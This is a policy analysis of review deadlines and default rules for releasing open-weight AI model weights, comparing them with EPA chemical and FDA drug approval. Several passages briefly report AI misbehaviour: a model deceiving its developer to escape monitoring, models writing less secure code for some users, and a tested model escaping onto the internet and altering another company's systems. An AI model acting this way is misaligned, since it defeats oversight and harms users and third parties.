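The Centre for Future Generations' proposal, by Özcan and colleagues, comes closest to deemed refusal because it requires credible evidence that the risks can be mitigated. A regulator that has not yet assessed the evidence can't have found it credible, so the weights would stay closed. In the United States, the *Freedman* safeguards would probably rule this out if weights count as speech.

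One option in Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* includes a version of the lapsing block. The agency would normally have to sue for any remedy, but it could impose a restriction first if a catastrophe were imminent. That restriction would be "reversed after a set period if a court does not uphold" it. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* similarly suggests that Congress may need to let the government restrict models temporarily, with mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. The center, a liberal think tank, wants those checks to apply to restrictions on open-weight models too.

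Under Anthropic's option, the developer wins if either the agency or the court fails to act. This is tolerable for a closed model, because a court that rules late can still order the company to restrict access. But if a block on releasing weights lasts 14 days and the court takes 20, the developer can publish them six days before the ruling. A law on weights should therefore keep the block in place until the court rules, and give the court a short deadline. The Pentagon Papers case went through three levels of courts in 15 days, so a deadline of a few weeks is not unrealistic.

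### Three cases

Suppose a law gives the regulator 30 days, and the regulator's team needs 10 days to test a model and can test only one at a time. The table shows what would happen under each default in three difficult situations.

| Default | Five models arrive together | Danger appears on day 29 | Developer withholds data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deemed approval | Two go out untested | Regulator must refuse on thin evidence or allow release | Developer gains |
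| Deemed refusal | Developers of two untested models get refusals | Weights stay closed, perhaps without reasons | Developer hurts itself |
| Single extension | Team tests all five | Testers get time to confirm the finding | Developer gets another month to stall |
| Lapsing block | Two go out untested | Weights stay closed if the court acts in time | Developer may publish and risk a fine |

The regulator could easily receive five models at once. Khan counts about five frontier labs in the United States, and a law on weights would probably cover smaller developers as well. By day 30, the team has tested three models. Under deemed approval, the developers of the other two may publish. If each model has a 10% chance of being dangerous, there is a 19% chance that at least one of the two is. The team can reduce this risk by testing the most capable models first. But a developer could exploit the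 queue by submitting four harmless variants of an old model along with a powerful new one. The law could prevent this by running the deadline for only one application per developer at a time.

Deemed refusal penalizes two developers for the regulator's workload. If they have to reapply, the regulator should at least test their models before any newly submitted ones.

A 30-day extension solves the problem if the rush is temporary, because the team finishes the last two models on days 40 and 50. If five new models arrive every month, the extension can't make up for the permanent shortage of staff. One model will have reached the end of its extension untested by the end of the third month, and two more will do so every month after that.

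An emergency block doesn't help here, because the regulator knows nothing about the two untested models and so has no evidence of an emergency. Anthropic's list of violations includes cases where an independent evaluator had too little time, so the agency could sue if the private evaluators were overbooked. But without signs of imminent danger, it couldn't stop the release while the lawsuit was pending.

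Suppose that on day 29, one day before the deadline, a tester gets a result suggesting that the model can guide a novice through a difficult step in making a pathogen. Repeating the experiment will take three weeks. Under deemed approval, the regulator must refuse within a day on the basis of a single unconfirmed result, or the weights can be released. Under OpenAI's blueprint, CAISI could only report the finding and recommend changes. Under deemed refusal, the weights stay closed, but the developer may never learn why.

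A single extension suits this case best. In the worked comparison, publishing a safe model was worth 8 units immediately and 6 after six months, so a month's delay reduces that value by about a third of a unit. Publishing a dangerous model immediately does 92 units of net damage. If another month of testing would show whether a model is dangerous, the extension is worthwhile when the chance of danger is above about 1 in 280. If the tests would catch only half of dangerous models, the chance must be above about 1 in 140.

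These thresholds are so low that a regulator could use the same reasoning to justify another extension every month, and the review would gradually become a ban. The limit of one extension prevents this, and the duty to state reasons makes the extension easier to check. For example, a regulator that says it needs three weeks to repeat an experiment has given a date when the work will end, which it wouldn't do by saying only that it needs more time.

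With a lapsing block, the regulator can act on day 29 but then has to persuade a court. If the block lasts only 14 days, the hearing will come before the testers have repeated the experiment, so the block should last at least as long as they need to confirm the result.

The developer's own staff might discover the danger. Anthropic's framework would make companies report critical safety incidents within 15 days, but it defines these as events such as stolen weights, actual harm and a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring. An alarming test result would not count. A law with a review deadline would need a separate duty to report such results immediately.

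Under deemed approval, a developer can benefit from withholding data. Suppose that on day 3 the regulator asks for the raw results of the developer's biology tests and a copy of the model without its safeguards, and the developer sends neither. The regulator can't finish its review, but the model is still approved when the deadline passes. The phrase "other constraints" in OpenAI's blueprint is broad enough to cover this situation, though OpenAI probably didn't intend it to.

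The remedy is to list the required data in the statute and start the 30 days only when the developer has submitted all of it. The regulator could ask for more, but the 30 days would keep running. This avoids the defect in the Dallas licensing law, which let officials control when the deadline took effect.

Under deemed refusal, a developer that stalls only delays its own release. But the regulator can stall too, by asking for data it doesn't need and waiting for the deadline. The statutory list also helps here, because a court hearing an appeal could treat delivery of the listed data as proof that the developer had met its obligations.

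Under Anthropic's framework, the evaluator would have a right to the full risk report, the developer's most capable models and reasonable answers to questions. If the evaluator were denied access, the agency would have grounds to sue. Developers would face penalties for false statements, and the penalties for skipping a required evaluation would rise with repeated violations and with the company's worldwide revenue. Protecting whistleblowers would also help, since an agency can't demand test results it doesn't know exist. But missing data alone doesn't show that a catastrophe is imminent, so the agency might be unable to impose an emergency block, and the developer could publish the weights and pay the fine without handing over the data.

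### How Washington settled on 30 days

The shorter the review period, the more often the regulator misses the deadline and the law's default decides the outcome. The first draft of the US executive order on AI provided for a 90-day voluntary review of frontier models, but the White House scrapped that draft in May. Industry leaders pressed for 14 days, according to The Record's *White House unveils pared-back AI executive order*. The order that President Trump signed on June 2 sets the period at 30 days.

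Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had helped shape the first draft. David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, then told the president that the industry feared it would harm innovation and hurt its ability to compete with China. According to *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the shorter period was the only major change from the leaked draft.

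The table shows the three periods applied to the ten-day testing team when five models arrive at once. As before, a model's value to its developer is assumed to halve every six months.

| Review period | Origin | Models tested in time | Value lost if the developer waits the full period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | May draft | 5 | 29% |
| 30 days | June order | 3 | 11% |
| 14 days | Reported industry request | 1 | 5% |

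Thirty days looks like a reasonable compromise on these figures, but the figures assume that each test takes ten days. Actual holds this summer lasted 18 days for Anthropic's Fable and 13 for the preview stage of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Testing weights with the safeguards removed could easily take longer.

The White House order lets developers give the government access to a model for "up to 30 days" before they release it to other trusted partners. Press reports described this as a period before public release, but the public launch can come later. GPT-5.6's 13-day wait began when trusted partners got access, so it would have come after this period.

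The order has no rule for an unfinished review and didn't need one, because it created no duty to wait and expressly ruled out a licensing requirement. On paper, the developer may therefore release the model. But the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's models ten days after Trump signed the order, so another developer might reasonably hesitate to launch on day 31 without a reply. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls the arrangement an involuntary preapproval system in practice. The foundation usually opposes heavy regulation of AI, while the Center for American Progress supports more of it, so their agreement carries some weight.

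Officials designed the detailed framework over the summer and finalized it in August. It was still secret in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Conner (2026), who also wrote the Center for American Progress article, noted in *The Many Open Questions* in mid-October that the public still didn't know which models the framework covered. If the framework does include a default for when the regulator doesn't answer in time, only the government and the companies it has briefed know what it is.

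### Why the framework leaves out open weights

The White House AI vetting plan would exempt American open-weight models, according to three people familiar with the policy who spoke to POLITICO (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, 2026). The review period for an exempt model would in effect be zero days.

The White House had not explained the decision when Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* suggested two likely reasons for it: a review achieves little if users can remove the safeguards afterwards, and officials want more American open models to compete with Chinese ones. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, had said the administration was "extremely interested in looking at ways to build US open source".

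The point about safeguards is an objection only to a review that tests the safeguards. Testers can remove them first and measure what the model can do without them, as OpenAI did before it released gpt-oss. MacCarthy (2026) instead replies, in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, that people can also strip the safety features from closed models by fine-tuning or distillation. This reply is weaker, because a company that offers fine-tuning on its own computers can monitor it and close an account.

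Competition with China is a better reason for being lenient with open models. But Hedlin wants the government to make *safer* open-weight models a national priority, and exempting models from testing doesn't make them safer. The July open letter signed by Microsoft and other companies correctly notes that closed models aren't inherently safe either, since attackers can breach them. This is a reason to test both kinds.

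According to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), a report based on American press accounts, the framework covers only models with state-of-the-art cyber abilities. The exemption therefore makes a difference only when an open model is good enough to need a review. This weakens any defense of the exemption based on open models being less capable than the best closed ones. Xinhua adds that exempt models might face review later if their abilities jump, but this would solve the problem only if the review came before the developer published the improved version.

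MacCarthy's best example is Meta's Muse Spark. During cybersecurity testing, an outside tester's mistake let version 1.1, a closed model, get onto the internet, where it altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of version 1.2. MacCarthy sees no sense in dropping the tests for the newer model just because anyone will be able to download it. The exemption also gives developers an incentive to publish, since a company can avoid a review of its closed model by irreversibly releasing the weights.

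MacCarthy would also ban dangerous open models that fail their tests. He argues that the ban could be enforced because most people get weights from sites such as Hugging Face or run them on large cloud services, and American law can reach both. He concedes that foreign data centers are harder to reach and that regulating them would require international cooperation, above all with China. He thinks the United States would have more leverage in those talks if every model had to pass a safety review to enter the American market.

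The exemption probably does little harm while American open models trail Chinese ones, because holding back a model like Amazon's Ergo protects nobody. But the government could get the same benefit by exempting any model that is no more dangerous than one already available for download. Unlike the current exemption, that rule would not cover an American open model with new dangerous abilities.

### Antitrust protection in exchange for weights

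In October 2026, the Manhattan Institute proposed antitrust protection for AI labs so that they could cooperate on security, including against theft and distillation of their models. In return, any lab that claimed the protection would have to publish its open-weight versions on schedule, once each had passed its independent evaluation.

The institute notes that the big labs don't publish even their older models, partly because they fear distillation. It hopes regular releases would give developers an alternative to Chinese models, which independent tests found much easier to jailbreak and hijack. Several of these models also wrote less secure code for some users than for others. Because many companies can host an open model, competition among them would push prices down toward the cost of computing.

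The offer works only if labs want the protection badly enough. Schnabel and Crane (2026), in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, support a bill to ensure that antitrust law doesn't deter legitimate cooperation on AI security. If Congress passed it without conditions, labs would have less reason to accept the offer. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request for an exemption a ruse. The companies have also asked for permission to coordinate a slowdown in AI development, which is broader than security cooperation. The Trump administration has dismissed that request as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

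The length of the schedule would largely determine what the public got in return. With open-weight models about three months behind the best closed ones, a model that a lab published a year after launch would be roughly nine months behind the best Chinese open model. Some customers might still choose it for security reasons, but it would hardly displace Chinese models. To publish the best open model in the world, the lab would have to release the weights within about three months of launch. The evaluation would then matter a great deal, because the model would still have abilities that no open model matched.

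A developer that wants to publish its weights will want quick approval, but a lab that earns its money from closed models may prefer a late approval or a refusal. It could withhold data from the regulator to cause a delay, and every month of delay would protect its sales. Treating a missed deadline as a refusal would reward this tactic, while treating it as an approval would force the lab to release weights before anyone had finished testing them.

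A failed evaluation raises the same difficulty. If failure had no consequences, a lab could submit models it expected to fail and keep its antitrust protection without publishing anything. If failure ended the protection, the lab would have a strong reason to press the evaluator to pass a dangerous model. A better rule would require the lab to publish, by the same date, its most capable model that passes. If the evaluator was late, the lab could publish an older model that had already passed, so the public would still get weights on schedule.

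The lab also shouldn't choose its own evaluator, because under the Manhattan Institute's trade it might pick a strict one. Anthropic's framework suggests randomly assigning highly rated evaluators to developers, which would also keep companies from picking lenient ones.

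## What chemical and drug regulation show about clocks and gates

No country is known to have required either a fixed delay or a regulator's approval before model weights are released, so evidence of how such rules work must come from other products. The United States has used both rules for chemicals and drugs. The chemical case is the closest to an experiment, because Congress replaced one rule with the other in 2016 while the agency and the industry stayed the same.

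### The 90-day rule for new chemicals

Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, a company must notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before it makes or imports a new chemical. Until 2016, the company could start production 90 days after giving notice unless EPA found an unreasonable risk and acted on it. EPA's *Statistics for the New Chemicals Program under TSCA* estimates that the agency made a formal finding on about 20% of new chemicals, and dropped the rest from review and let them go to market.

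Since June 2016, a company has had to wait to start production until EPA makes a finding on the chemical's risk and imposes any restrictions that follow from it. EPA still has 90 days, which it can extend by up to 90 more. If the deadline passes without a finding, the company can't start production, whereas before June 2016 it could.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, measured how long the new reviews took. The table uses figures from GAO's *EPA Chemical Reviews* (2023). The last column is the share of approved or refused chemicals that EPA restricted or barred.

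| Year EPA finished the review | Within 90 days | 91 to 180 days | Over 180 days | Restricted or barred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 7% | 40% | 53% | 88% |
| 2018 | 3% | 8% | 89% | 73% |
| 2019 | 14% | 17% | 69% | 18% |
| 2020 | 8% | 22% | 70% | 45% |
| 2021 | 6% | 24% | 71% | 58% |
| 2022, to mid-May | 0% | 10% | 90% | 80% |

EPA finished 66% of its reviews within 90 days in a count that ran only from late June to the end of December 2016. The figure is misleading because such a short period left out the slow reviews.

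GAO's figures begin on the day the law changed, so they don't include the average review time under the old rule. But under that rule, four out of five chemicals went to market without a finding, normally after 90 days. In every year from 2017, most of the reviews EPA completed took more than six months. In May 2022, EPA was still reviewing 10% of the notices it had received in 2018.

The backlog has hardly shrunk since then. EPA had 564 cases under review in April 2025, including applications for exemptions from the full process. The law firm Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid Year Update* (2026) puts the backlog at 571 on June 1, 2026, down from 584 in January. The industry group American Chemistry Council (2026) counted 446 new chemicals under full review in January, and 307 of them had waited at least a year. In its mid-2026 count, 416 of 453 were past the deadline.

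Companies are responsible for some of this waiting. Of the 427 full notices pending in April 2025, 136 were on hold until the company sent information or signed an order. At its fiscal year 2024 pace of 216 completed notices, EPA would take about two years to clear the 427.

There are some signs that EPA is working faster. The law firm Bergeson & Campbell reports that EPA completed 135 cases in fiscal 2025, down from 165 the year before, but that the 18 chemicals both submitted and decided during the year took less than six months on average. That average is weaker evidence than it looks, because it leaves out any case still unfinished at the end of the year.

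EPA says it has hardly missed a deadline. Its rules let a company voluntarily suspend the 90-day period, and EPA obtained a suspension in almost every case that ran longer. A company has little reason to refuse, because it can't start production without a finding. A law on weights that treated the regulator's silence as refusal could also end up with a deadline that is routinely suspended, unless it limited suspensions to, say, 30 days in total.

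The new rule also brought more restrictions. Before 2016, EPA made findings on only a fifth of new chemicals, so it can't have used findings to restrict many more than that. It restricted or barred the chemicals in 57% of the 1,801 notices it decided between June 2016 and April 2025. It barred only 23, some of them just until the company had done more tests, and a federal appeals court threw out nine of those decisions in 2024. Companies withdrew another 466 notices, in some cases presumably because they expected a bad result.

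The share of chemicals that EPA restricted or barred fell from 88% in 2017 to 18% in 2019 and was back up to 80% in early 2022, although Congress had not changed the standard. The mix of chemicals may have varied, but probably not enough to explain these changes. The gate seems to have been much easier to pass for a company that filed in 2019 than for one that filed in 2017.

### What else changed in 2016

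Requiring EPA to make a finding on every chemical increased its workload about fivefold. An approval rule brings this extra work because the agency can no longer drop the cases that look harmless. But Congress also chose to keep the budget roughly level for six years.

The EPA office that reviews chemicals had about 300 staff in 2018 and 305 in 2022, fewer than the 374 it estimated it needed. In June 2022, the division for new chemicals had two specialists in human health effects. A reorganization in October 2020 had moved about 15% of its reviewers to work on chemicals already on the market, which the 2016 amendment also required EPA to evaluate on a schedule.

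The amendment let EPA charge fees to cover up to a quarter of its costs. According to EPA, its 2018 fee rule brought in only about 13% of a cost estimate that was too low. The fees may have discouraged applicants. Companies submitted 371 standard notices in fiscal 2018 and 178 in the next fiscal year, which began in the month EPA finalized the fee rule. Some companies may also have filed early to avoid the fees, and slow reviews may have deterred others. By 2024 the number had fallen to 167, less than half the fiscal 2018 number, yet the backlog has persisted.

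GAO blamed poor workforce planning for part of the delay. EPA accepted GAO's recommendation but said lack of money mattered more. EPA also blamed companies that send in missing data late, which forces reviewers to redo their risk assessments and can add months. This supports the earlier suggestion that the statute list the required data.

The chemical case is therefore good evidence of what happens when a legislature adopts an approval rule without funding it, but weaker evidence about a well-funded rule. GAO studied deadlines and staffing, and did not estimate whether the stricter reviews had prevented any harm. Industry representatives told GAO that new chemicals are typically safer than the ones they replace, so delay keeps people exposed to the older ones. An environmental health group replied that Congress wanted thorough reviews and that speed is the wrong way to judge them.

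### A clock for trials, a gate for sales

American drug law uses both a fixed delay and regulator approval for the same product. A company that wants to test a new drug on people files an application with the FDA. The trial may start 30 days later unless the FDA imposes a clinical hold, an order to delay or suspend the trial. The company needs the FDA's approval to sell the drug.

| | Testing a drug on people | Selling it |
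|---|---|---|
| If the FDA doesn't respond | The trial may start after 30 days | The company may not sell the drug |
| Who takes the drug | Volunteers under medical supervision | Anyone with a prescription |
| How often the FDA objects at first | 8.9% of filings (fiscal 2013) | 24% of priority and 32% of standard applications (filed in fiscal 2024) |

In fiscal 2013, the FDA's drug center received 1,410 initial filings for drug trials and put 125 on hold. More than half of the held trials got permission to go ahead within a year. The figures for approval to sell drugs come from an FDA report on applications that it did not approve in the first round of review. Many drugs win approval in a later round.

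The share of trials put on hold depends partly on how the agency works with companies. The FDA's center for biological products, such as vaccines and gene therapies, put 26% of filings on hold in fiscal 2021 but only 8.4% in the first three quarters of fiscal 2024, according to RAPS's *FDA official offers insights on clinical holds, use of AI at CBER* (2024). An FDA official credited earlier meetings with companies, new procedures for imposing holds and better staff training. The center had also faced political pressure. Pink Sheet's *Gene And Cell Therapy Clinical Holds Decline* (2023) reports that two members of Congress had complained about holds over problems that a conversation might have solved.

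The easier rule makes sense for the untested drug because a first trial typically involves a few dozen people, who have agreed to the risk and whom doctors watch closely. If something goes wrong, the FDA can stop the trial the same day. A drug on sale may reach millions of patients before anyone notices a rare side effect.

The trial also produces the evidence for the later decision. If the FDA demanded proof that a drug was safe in humans before any human could take it, no drug could pass. A drug company has to run trials to find out whether a drug is safe, just as an oil company has to drill to find out whether there is oil. After the trials, the drug company has the data, so it is fair to make it prove its case.

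Applied to AI, the same reasoning would set a fixed delay for the stages of release that a developer can reverse and require regulator approval for publishing the weights. A developer could offer paid access soon after giving notice, unless the regulator objected, and use what it learned to apply for permission to publish. The comparison is imperfect because the people a model might harm, unlike volunteers in a drug trial, have not agreed to the risk.

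A 30-day clock also doesn't guarantee a quick start. Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Makes Case for Overhauling Early Clinical Development to Reclaim US Leadership* (2026) reports that the first phase of human testing can take up to two years in the United States, against about nine months in China. The 30 days are a small part of that time, and preparing the filing can take a company far longer than the legal wait. The FDA has started a pilot program to speed up the first phase.

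### Fees in exchange for deadlines

Until the 1990s, critics of the drug lag complained mainly that the FDA took too long over drugs it eventually approved. In 1992, Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act, which made companies pay for reviews of their applications. The FDA used the money to hire reviewers and promised to decide 90% of applications on time. The limit was six months for priority drugs, which offer a significant improvement over existing treatments, and 12 months for standard ones. In 1997, the standard limit fell to 10 months. If the FDA missed its goals, it risked losing tens of millions of dollars in fees.

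Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. The fees were not the only cause. In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn noted that review times were already falling before 1992 and attributed most of the improvement to extra staff. The drug center grew from 1,041 employees in 1981 to 2,395 in 2005, according to *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012) by Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues.

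The FDA received new funding along with its deadlines, while EPA had to take on new duties with a flat budget. In 2008 the FDA spent about $680 million on new drug reviews, roughly half of it from fees. EPA requested $75.5 million for its entire chemical review program in fiscal 2022. The agencies' needs differ because a drug application involves much more evidence than a chemical notice, but the contrast suggests that funding matters at least as much as the wording of the deadline.

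Fees would be harder to collect from developers who give their weights away. A large lab could easily pay for a review, but a university group might abandon a release rather than pay. The fall in chemical notices after 2018 is a reason to worry about this. A fee based on the developer's revenue would avoid most of the problem. Fees also make a regulator depend on the companies it judges, which is one reason researchers began to ask whether the FDA was approving drugs too quickly.

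### Do deadlines lead to worse approvals?

Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn compared drugs that the FDA approved shortly before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times. They checked which drugs later left the market for safety reasons or got a "black box" warning, the most serious kind on a drug's label. In their original results, published in March 2008, 14% of the near-deadline drugs had one of these problems, compared with 3% of the others. The near-deadline group included the painkiller Vioxx, which left the market in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

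The FDA rejected the conclusion. CTV News' *FDA deadlines may impact drug safety* quotes the agency's drug chief, Janet Woodcock, as saying, "FDA won't approve a drug if we are not ready." She pointed out that the agency could always refuse approval. The FDA also found mistakes in Carpenter's data. Carpenter admitted leaving out four or five black box warnings but said that the FDA's records had missed many. He published his raw data with a 151-page memo.

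KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports that, after corrections, 15% of the 88 drugs approved near a deadline had serious safety problems, compared with 5% of 226 others. Those percentages represent about 13 and 11 drugs, so reclassifying a few noticeably changes the ratio between the two rates. The corrections cut that ratio from nearly five to about three.

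The 2012 paper by Carpenter and colleagues used more data and separated two questions. They examined 1,034 drugs approved between 1950 and 2008 to find out whether deadlines change the timing of approvals. For each month of review, they estimated the chance that the FDA would approve a drug still waiting. After 1992, a priority drug's chance of approval was about eight times as high in the sixth month, when the deadline fell, as in the fourth. By the eighth month it had dropped to a twelfth of its peak. There was no such peak before 1992.

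For standard drugs, the peak came in month 12 while the limit was 12 months. When the limit fell to 10 months, a new peak appeared in month 10. That shift is hard to explain except by the deadline.

To find out whether the timing affected safety, they examined 337 drugs from after 1992, adjusting for factors such as the disease, the drug's novelty and the company's experience. A drug approved in the two months before its deadline had 3.3 times the odds of a later black box warning and 6.9 times the odds of a safety withdrawal. They suspect that reviewers short of time skimp on the last stages, when the agency settles the label and plans how to manage known risks.

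FDA economists Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli disputed this too. *Time Enough for Safety* argues that the 2012 analysis left out obvious alternative explanations and contained several clear errors. After correcting the data and adding variables, they found no robust or statistically significant link. Nardinelli had also written the FDA's 2008 reply, so neither side was neutral.

Later work by others gives Carpenter some support. *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (2017) followed 222 drugs and biological products approved from 2001 through 2010, and 32% of them had a safety problem after approval. Those approved near a deadline had 1.9 times the rate of these problems (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 3.05). Products that the FDA reviewed in under 200 days had fewer than half as many problems as the rest. If haste were the only cause, the products reviewed fastest should have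 had the most problems. Perhaps reviewers approve the easy drugs early and are left with the difficult ones as the deadline approaches, which would explain part of Carpenter's result.

Officials also rush when the law sets no deadline, so removing a legal deadline would not remove every reason to hurry. Cohen, Gurun and Li found in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (2021) that drug approvals around the world surge in December, at the ends of months and before major holidays. December surges account for about 20% of approvals, according to NBER's *Exploring the Timing of Reviews and Approvals of New Drugs* (2020), although December is only a twelfth of the year. The drugs approved in these surges were associated with more hospitalizations and deaths.

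There is strong evidence that deadlines bunch approvals and moderately good evidence that the bunched approvals are worse, but the size of the effect is uncertain. The studies provide little evidence about wrongful refusals, because Carpenter and colleagues included only drugs that the FDA eventually approved. They note that an official can meet a deadline by rejecting an application, which sends the work back to the company at little risk to the agency's reputation. Deadlines may therefore have delayed some drugs.

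For model weights, this supports the single extension described earlier. The FDA's 90% target also leaves some room for hard cases. But the agency has less reason to hurry once a drug has missed the deadline, so a similar rule for weights would need a final date for late cases.

### Where the comparison with weights breaks down

When the FDA approves a bad drug, it can strengthen the warning or get the drug off the market, as happened with Vioxx. Some patients may already have been harmed, but these steps help protect future ones. A regulator that hurriedly approved dangerous weights could not take either step. The same rate of mistakes would therefore do more harm, which favors a stricter rule for weights than for drugs.

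Chemicals are harder to take back than drugs, because some persist in soil and water for decades and because regulation is slow. In December 2016, EPA began evaluating ten chemicals already in use, including asbestos. By the end of 2022, it had proposed restrictions on only one, a type of asbestos. Even so, EPA can tell a factory to stop making a chemical.

EPA's most common decision is to grant permission with restrictions, such as a limit on the amount produced. This was the outcome for 44% of the 2,267 notices it had finished with by April 2025, including the withdrawn ones. A regulator of model weights could rarely use this option. It could attach conditions to a model's license, but it would have little hope of enforcing them against thousands of strangers who had downloaded the files. In many cases where EPA would impose a restriction, the regulator would have to either approve the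 release or refuse it.

Drug reviewers also have better evidence than a regulator of model weights would. They can rely on trials in volunteers, and doctors report side effects after approval. Carpenter and the FDA could argue about error rates only because someone had recorded the warnings and withdrawals. No comparable record exists for open-weight models. Users may also try to make a model more dangerous after it has passed its tests, which a chemical's users don't normally do. The regulator would have to predict what attackers might do with a model, using methods that are only a few years old.

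A gate is more practical for weights than for chemicals or drugs because the regulator would probably have fewer applications to review. EPA receives about 500 notices and applications a year, and the FDA's *CDER Drug and Non-Biosimilar Biologic IND Receipts* counts 1,960 new trial filings in 2025. A law that covered only the most capable open-weight models might produce a few dozen applications. A regulator with enough staff could examine every one, so it might avoid EPA's backlog as long as the legislature kept the capability threshold high.

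Foreign competition weakens the case for a long review of AI models. Foreign developers of open-weight models can supply the same kind of product while an American rival waits, and they give away equivalent models a few months after the originals appear. Chemical and drug companies abroad can't simply do the same, because American law requires notice for imported chemicals and approval for foreign drugs, and nobody normally gives away an equivalent drug so soon after the original.

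Drugs and chemicals also stay valuable for years, while models quickly lose their value. The table applies some of the waiting times above to a model that loses half its value every six months. It assumes that a foreign developer publishes an equally capable model four months after the review starts.

| Length of review | Where the figure comes from | Value left at approval | How long the foreign model has been out |
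|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Deadline for new chemicals | 71% | Not out yet |
| 10 months | Deadline for standard drugs | 31% | 6 months |
| 19 months | Average drug review in 2001 | 11% | 15 months |
| 24 months | EPA's backlog at its 2024 pace | 6% | 20 months |

The 19-month average was a success for the FDA because it was 14 months shorter than the average a decade earlier. A review that long would be close to a ban for a developer of open weights, and its last 15 months would protect nobody from the capability.
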